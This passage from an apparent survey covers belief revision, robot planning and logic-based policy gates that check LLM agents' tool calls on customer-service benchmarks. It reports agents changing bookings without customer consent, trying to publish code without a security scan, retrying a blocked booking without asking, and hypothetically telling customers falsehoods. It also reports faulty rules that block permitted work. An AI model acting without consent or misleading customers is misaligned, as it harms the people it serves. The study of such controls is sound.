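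Agents also need a way to correct beliefs that turn out to be false. The standard theory of *belief revision*, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, requires an agent to accept the new information and give up as little as possible of what it believed before. Suppose the robot believes that Tom is in his bedroom, that he always answers a knock, and that its microphone works. It knocks and hears nothing. At least one of the three beliefs must be false, but logic does not determine which:

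- If the robot gives up the belief that Tom is in the bedroom, it goes to look for him in the kitchen.
- If it gives up the belief that he always answers, he may be asleep or unconscious.
- If it gives up the belief that its microphone works, it should knock again and watch the door.

The designer therefore has to rank beliefs by how readily the robot should abandon them. If the robot gave up its belief about Tom's location before its beliefs about the microphone and his habits, it would leave a man who may need an ambulance. Explicit beliefs have an advantage here. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that symbolic world models help distinguish what an agent must relearn after a change from what it can keep.

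Xiao and colleagues try to prevent a robot from acting on false beliefs. Standard planning programs assume that all relevant information is available, and according to *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026), they cannot plan at all when an object's location is unknown. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a language model guesses the missing facts, and the robot marks each guess as true, false or unknown. The planner normally assigns a penalty of 1 point for using an object, but 10 points if a guess about it is still unknown, so its plans usually have the robot check the guess first.

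Researchers asked a robot in a real home for a zero-sugar drink. It guessed that one was in the fridge, took out a can, examined it from four sides and found it was the ordinary version. It then found the right can on the kitchen island. Another robot guessed that a button on a microwave would add ten seconds, saw that it added five, and changed its plan. In the simulations, planners that could not add such guesses failed consistently.

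For Tom's candles, checking would be better than relying on either definition of "safe", because the robot could find out what the oxygen machine does before striking a match. But checks take time and can go wrong. Xiao and colleagues' robot sometimes mistook a fish burger for a chicken one. It also found out which switch controlled a light by pressing one, a method that could be dangerous with a gas cooker. People may also move things after the robot has looked. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) addresses this by having robots gather new observations and replan.

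A more basic limitation is that the robot investigates only what its task requires. It checks for sugar because the instruction mentions sugar, and Xiao and colleagues assume that instructions name any concept the robot lacks. A robot told to "light the candles" would therefore not check for oxygen, which the instruction does not mention.

### Robots that learn new rules and symbols

In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) tested what happens when an agent's rules stop working. They started with a simulated robot arm that almost always succeeded in putting a can in a bin, then made one change at a time, such as placing a locked door in front of the bin or turning off the light. Agents that only replanned, or only learned by trial and error, never succeeded after any of the five changes, even with 500,000 steps of practice. Hybrid agents, which plan with symbols but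 learn new movements by trial and error, adapted to all five.

When a planned action fails, Lorang and colleagues' agent explores and writes new action rules from what it observes. It might learn, for example, that it can reach a table only if the door is open. But it needed tens of thousands of steps to adapt to a change, which would be impractical in Tom's kitchen. It also builds new rules only from symbols it already has, so it couldn't learn the rule about the door without a symbol for open doors.

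Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested an agent that can add to its symbolic description of the world. SCOPE checks each plan for logical errors, carries it out, and uses any failures to add or correct facts. It may learn, for instance, that it cannot pick up an object only after trying to. Zhan and colleagues compared it with NESYC, an earlier hybrid that uses a conventional planner, on simulated household tasks. The figures are the percentage of tasks each completed:

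| Setting | NESYC | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| One room, nothing changes by itself | 90.1 | 88.2 |
| One room, things change during the task | 77.8 | 85.4 |
| One room, tasks begin to need unfamiliar actions | 56.3 | 87.6 |
| Several rooms, tasks begin to need unfamiliar actions | 50.9 | 79.4 |

NESYC did slightly better than SCOPE in the familiar room, but its success rate there fell by more than a third when tasks needed actions that its symbols did not cover. SCOPE's success rate hardly fell in that room, although its description of the world contained only about two thirds of the relevant facts in the tasks with unfamiliar actions.

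Both experiments depend on failures that the agent can detect. Zhan and colleagues use a simulator in which a program reports failed actions, and they acknowledge that such feedback is harder to get in the real world. An ethical mistake may not cause any action to fail. If Tom's robot enters his bedroom uninvited to deliver a tablet, every step succeeds, so the robot has nothing to learn from unless Tom complains.

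Unforeseen changes also cause problems for agents built on language models. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven language models on computer tasks, then changed one thing that a successful solution had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Every task remained solvable, but average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent on one set of tasks, from 63.6 to 37.6 percent on another, and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent on a third. The agents often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out what was wrong. Telling them what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss.

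### Asking a person

An agent can also hand a difficult decision to a person. In Alves and colleagues' other example, the pedestrian is hurrying across as before, but a car is close behind. One plan scores 10 for the pedestrian's safety and the other scores 10 for the passengers' safety, so the agent warns the human driver to take over. The driver might have a second or two to understand the situation and act, which is probably too little for someone who was reading a book. Tom's robot usually has more time and could phone his daughter, but she won't always answer, and she would soon stop listening if it called about every new vase.

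The person may also be mistaken or dishonest. In Briggs's example, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, or that the owner has given the tower away. If the robot believes either claim, it knocks the tower down. Briggs also imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This robot resists the tricks, but it also ignores an honest user who mixed up two towers and is trying to explain. Briggs suggests that the robot should ask whether the person realises what the order would do, which would at least help with honest mistakes.

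An agent has to recognise that it needs help before it can ask for it. Alves and colleagues' agent hands over when two plans have equal scores, and other agents could do so when their beliefs conflict or an action fails. None of these things happens in the birthday cake example. The robot has a complete proof that lighting the candles is safe, so it has no reason to call anyone.

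## Can logical rules make a language-model agent compliant and explainable?

A language model told to light Tom's birthday candles might well object because of the oxygen machine, since it has learned from many texts about fires and hospitals. But it has no written rules that a person could read in advance, and it sometimes ignores its instructions. In a design that spread in 2026, a language model proposes each action, and a separate program, the policy gate, checks it against logical rules before the agent acts. The gate does much the same job as Arkin's ethical governor, but it is used mostly for shops and airlines.

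### One booking, step by step

Most of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and must follow a company's written policy. The agent acts by calling tools, such as `book_reservation`. Under the airline policy, it must list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, and it cannot modify basic-economy flights.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a gate with rules for both clauses. In the notation used for Tom's robot, they would look roughly like this:

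```
block(T) :- changes_booking(T), not user_confirmed.
block(update_flights(R)) :- basic_economy(R).
```

The first rule is a precondition, which blocks a call until the gate has a record that the customer agreed. The second is a prohibition, which blocks a call only if the gate has a record that the ticket is basic economy. Missing information therefore blocks the call under the first rule but not under the second, just as it had opposite effects under the two definitions of "safe". NOMOS favors preconditions for clauses about consent and authority.

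NOMOS takes its facts only from the results of tools and from the customer's own messages, so the language model can't satisfy the first rule by asserting that the customer agreed. One recorded booking went as follows:

1. The customer confirms a booking, and the gate records the confirmation.
2. The model calls `book_reservation`. The gate finds the confirmation, allows the call and marks the confirmation as used.
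3. The booking tool rejects the call because some data is in the wrong format.
4. The model tries again without asking the customer. The gate has no unused confirmation, so it blocks the call and returns an error with the rule's identifier, AIR-AUTO-PRE-10, and the policy sentence behind it.
5. The model apologises to the customer for a "system restriction" and transfers the case to a human, with a note that cites AIR-AUTO-PRE-10.

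Yu and colleagues defend the refusal by arguing that an agent that keeps retrying can drift from what the customer approved. That is sensible, but the model made poor use of the refusal. The error message contained everything the model needed to fix the problem, and it could have asked the customer to confirm again.

### Two other gates

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their gate in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

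- At least one rule permits the call.
- Every requirement that applies to it is met.
- No prohibition applies to it.
- No rule ran into missing or malformed data.

The last condition ensures that missing data can never count as permission. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's verdicts always match the formal meaning of its rules. The rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

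*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a third gate, FORGE. Its rules are written in a version of Datalog, which is related to but simpler than the logic programs that can have several answer sets or none. A FORGE policy always has exactly one set of conclusions, so there are never two verdicts to choose between.

FORGE also records which events could have influenced which others. In one of its applications, a coding agent may publish code only if a security scan has passed since the latest edits, so any edit after a scan requires a new one. When one agent tried to publish without a scan, FORGE blocked the attempt with a message to run one. The scan found an unsafe database query that the agent had written, which it fixed before publishing.

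### Fewer violations, by several counts

Yu and colleagues ran a 26-billion-parameter open model on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, several times each, with and without the gate. The gate's own rules could hardly detect violations that the gate had missed, so they counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
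| Retail: changes that broke a rule | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The most common violation was making a change without the customer's confirmation. The count above assumes that one "yes" can't cover several changes that the agent announced together. If it can, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8 percent for the airline and 13.6 percent for the shop, and the rates with the gate are 2.6 and 5.3 percent. The gate still makes a large difference, but much of the 66.3 percent comes from requiring a separate "yes" for each change.

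With the gate, which blocked 226 attempts, the airline agent also made only a third as many changes. The retail agent made nearly as many changes as before, so inactivity doesn't explain its improvement. Of its 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses for which the gate had no rule, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids without LeanGuard, and none with it. The proof guarantees this result, provided that every call passes through the gate and the gate's facts are correct.

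The written policy is a harder test because the formal policy covers only part of it. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to check whether any executed call broke the written policy. It flagged violations in 9.7 percent of conversations without the gate, 5.6 percent when the gate only refused calls, and 6.5 percent when the gate also gave reasons. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant.

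An audit of the 88 conversations that the judge flagged in the last group found that some involved requirements nobody had formalised. In others, the gate had relied on false evidence of consent, because a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes did so incorrectly. The judge also made errors, such as flagging 18 roaming activations that the gate had correctly allowed because the phone was abroad.

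Yu and colleagues' audit gives another reason to be wary of such judges. A language model disagreed with their handwritten rules on 77 of 159 calls, and the conversation record showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases. The rules were clearly wrong in three, and most of the rest depended on how the policy was interpreted. The 5.6 and 6.5 percent figures are therefore a rough indication of remaining problems, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

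More capable models still need a system that can block their calls. When Palumbo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The most common reason was again that the agent had skipped a check or acted without consent.

### Can a gated agent still do its job?

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which agents completed their task:

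| Gate | Tasks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Airline | 39.2 | 47.6 |
| NOMOS | Retail | 52.4 | 50.2 |
| LeanGuard, refusals only | Airline, retail and telecom | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| LeanGuard, refusals with reasons | Airline, retail and telecom | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| FORGE | Airline | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| FORGE | Retail | 86.3 | 87.4 |

NOMOS did not significantly change success rates on a single attempt, but its airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row. LeanGuard significantly reduced success when it refused without giving reasons, but not when it gave them.

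A gate can improve an agent's score on the airline benchmark because the benchmark checks the final state of the booking database, and a forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong. Sometimes the agent can succeed without changing the database at all. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, success rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent with the gate, although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 attempts. At least 89 of its 117 successes therefore involved no change. Making no change may well be right when a customer wants something the policy forbids, but the same gain would be unlikely in a job where most requests are legitimate.

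The scores also include as successes some attempts that broke a rule, such as 52 of the 239 successful retail attempts without NOMOS. If only successes without violations count, the gate raised retail success from 41.0 to 47.8 percent. If one "yes" is allowed to cover several changes, the rise is only from 47.1 to 47.8 percent.

Giving agents reasons for a refusal helps them recover from it, but only modestly. When LeanGuard gave reasons, its agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1 percent of the refused actions, compared with 5.5 percent without reasons. FORGE's more capable agents completed about four in five of the tasks in which it had refused something.

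### From written policy to logic

The gates can enforce a company's policy only after it has been translated into rules. Language models did at least some of the translation in all three projects, and Palumbo and colleagues state that such a translation "carries no formal guarantee".

The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. NOMOS's language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that look up user IDs, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool. The home-care rule that required an unconscious person's consent to an emergency call had a similar fault.

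Yu and colleagues detect such faults with simple checks on each rule and the list of available tools, without needing a theorem prover. For the authentication rule, the repair is to exempt the two lookup tools. They had the language model translate each policy five times, and found these defects among the candidate rules:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
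| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on details that the tool doesn't use | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

Most candidates were repeats, so the same mistake can appear several times in these totals. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

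These checks show whether a rule can work, but not whether it matches the policy. One telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the language model produced a rule that forbade requesting payment *while a bill was overdue*. The rule passed every check. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

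NOMOS's rule contains a subtler mistake that replaying conversations did not expose. The airline lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocks these upgrades too. The handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations had the same mistake, so 10 of the 234 violations they counted for the airline agent were upgrades that broke no other rule. Palumbo and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a condition that the flights are changing.

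Translators can also disagree about what a clause requires. The three gates interpret "explicit user confirmation" differently:

| Gate | What a customer's "yes" covers |
|---|---|
| FORGE, airline rules | Any later change in the conversation |
| NOMOS | One attempt at a change |
| LeanGuard | One attempt at the exact change the customer approved |

Suppose a customer says yes to an extra bag, and the agent adds it and then cancels her return flight. FORGE's confirmation rule would allow the cancellation, though another rule might still block it. The other two gates would require a new "yes". Each gate correctly enforces its own interpretation of confirmation, so a claim that a gate prevents every forbidden action means little to someone who hasn't read its rules.

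FORGE's gate doesn't enforce a policy clause that nobody has translated into a rule. The airline policy requires agents to make only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's rules omit this requirement. Agents made several calls at once in 34.0 percent of tool-using turns with the gate and 34.5 percent without it.

Even a well-translated rule needs the right facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied formal rules to recorded runs. The recordings rarely included approvals, so the rules could do little more than flag risky types of action, and they flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

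### How well do language models handle logic programs?

*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on ready-made answer set programs. The best model scored 98.2 percent at deciding whether a single statement was true, false or unknown. But when the models had to compute a whole answer set, they were right only 23.2 percent of the time on average, and 8.6 percent on programs from real-world sources. Those models are now old. A gate also uses a conventional program to draw the conclusions, so it depends on whether a language model can write the right rules, not on whether it can compute answer sets.

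Earlier results on writing rules were also mediocre. *ASP-Bench* (2026) cites a best accuracy of 58.5 percent on 200 problems stated in ordinary language. One remedy is to have a solver run what the model writes. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025), the solver accepts or rejects a model's attempts at logic puzzles by checking for errors and for an answer of the expected size. It can also check unfinished programs, since each new constraint should reduce the number of possible answers.

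Newer models do much better. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026), models wrote complete programs for answering questions about visual scenes, and a solver tested the programs. Three of the four strongest models scored 100 percent on one benchmark and 92.8 to 98.8 percent on another. On a third benchmark, three models scored between 92.7 and 95.3 percent.

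So writing a working logic program is no longer the main obstacle. But a translated policy is still harder to test than a translated question about a picture. Researchers can check the program's answer about a picture against the right one, whereas a company's policy rarely comes with hundreds of cases and agreed verdicts. A solver would run the backwards telecom rule without reporting an error, since nothing is wrong with the rule's logic.

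### Why the gate refused, and why the model asked

These gates can report which rule each refused call broke, and that account is faithful because the gate refused the call by applying that rule. The accompanying text is less reliable. NOMOS adds the policy sentence the rule came from, so a customer who wants a permitted cabin upgrade may hear that basic-economy flights cannot be modified. LeanGuard's proofs also don't cover its hints to the agent.

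LeanGuard's method can also look for a similar call that the rules would allow. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 past refusals caused by a wrong detail. For 88 of them, it found an alternative and proved that the rules permitted it. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method instead of a different one. This comes close to a contrastive explanation, since it shows what would have had to be different for the call to be allowed. LeanGuard doesn't yet offer these alternatives while an agent is running.

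Explanations of allowed actions vary more. LeanGuard allows a call only if a rule permits it, so it can cite that rule and the requirements the call met. NOMOS allows any call its rules don't block. If no rule covers a tool, NOMOS can report only that no rule blocked the call.

None of the gates can explain why the model proposed the action. Sankar and colleagues write that their guarantee concerns "the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning", and FORGE is designed to treat the model as a black box. In the failed booking, the gate can explain why it refused the second attempt, but not why the model retried without asking. If a customer wants to know why the agent booked a flight with a stopover instead of a direct one, the gate can show only that the policy allowed it. A BDI agent could report the goal and beliefs behind its choice. A language model can also write a plausible reason,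 but the gate cannot check whether that reason influenced the proposal.

### Is obeying the policy ethical?

Many of the rules in these studies are a company's terms of business. Some protect customers, such as the rule that the agent must ask before it cancels a flight, but others may not. Under FORGE's airline rules, the agent cannot send compensation for a cancelled flight unless the passenger asks for it. A fully compliant agent would therefore not compensate a stranded passenger who didn't know that compensation existed.

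The gates are also limited to checking tool calls. If an agent falsely tells a customer that her ticket can't be refunded, it has called no tool, so the gate has nothing to block. The harm can be much worse in medicine. Sankar and colleagues point out that an agent can give a wrong diagnosis or ignore an allergy in a reply, without calling a tool.

A designer could also send every message through the gate, but the gate would then need a way to interpret each message. Palumbo and colleagues did this for an assistant that holds several people's private information. Some of their rules use a language model to check whether a reply reveals too much, and they accept that these checks are "inherently probabilistic". These rules are still logical, but their results are only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the text.

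A gate also cannot make an agent fulfil a duty, because it can only block actions. If a language model controlled Tom's robot, a gate could keep the robot out of the bathroom. But the gate would have nothing to check if the model never proposed reminding Tom about his tablet. The designer would need a separate monitor with a deadline, like those Costantini describes.

When the rules are wrong, a gate also blocks correct proposals from the model, such as a permitted cabin upgrade or going into the bathroom to help Tom after a fall.
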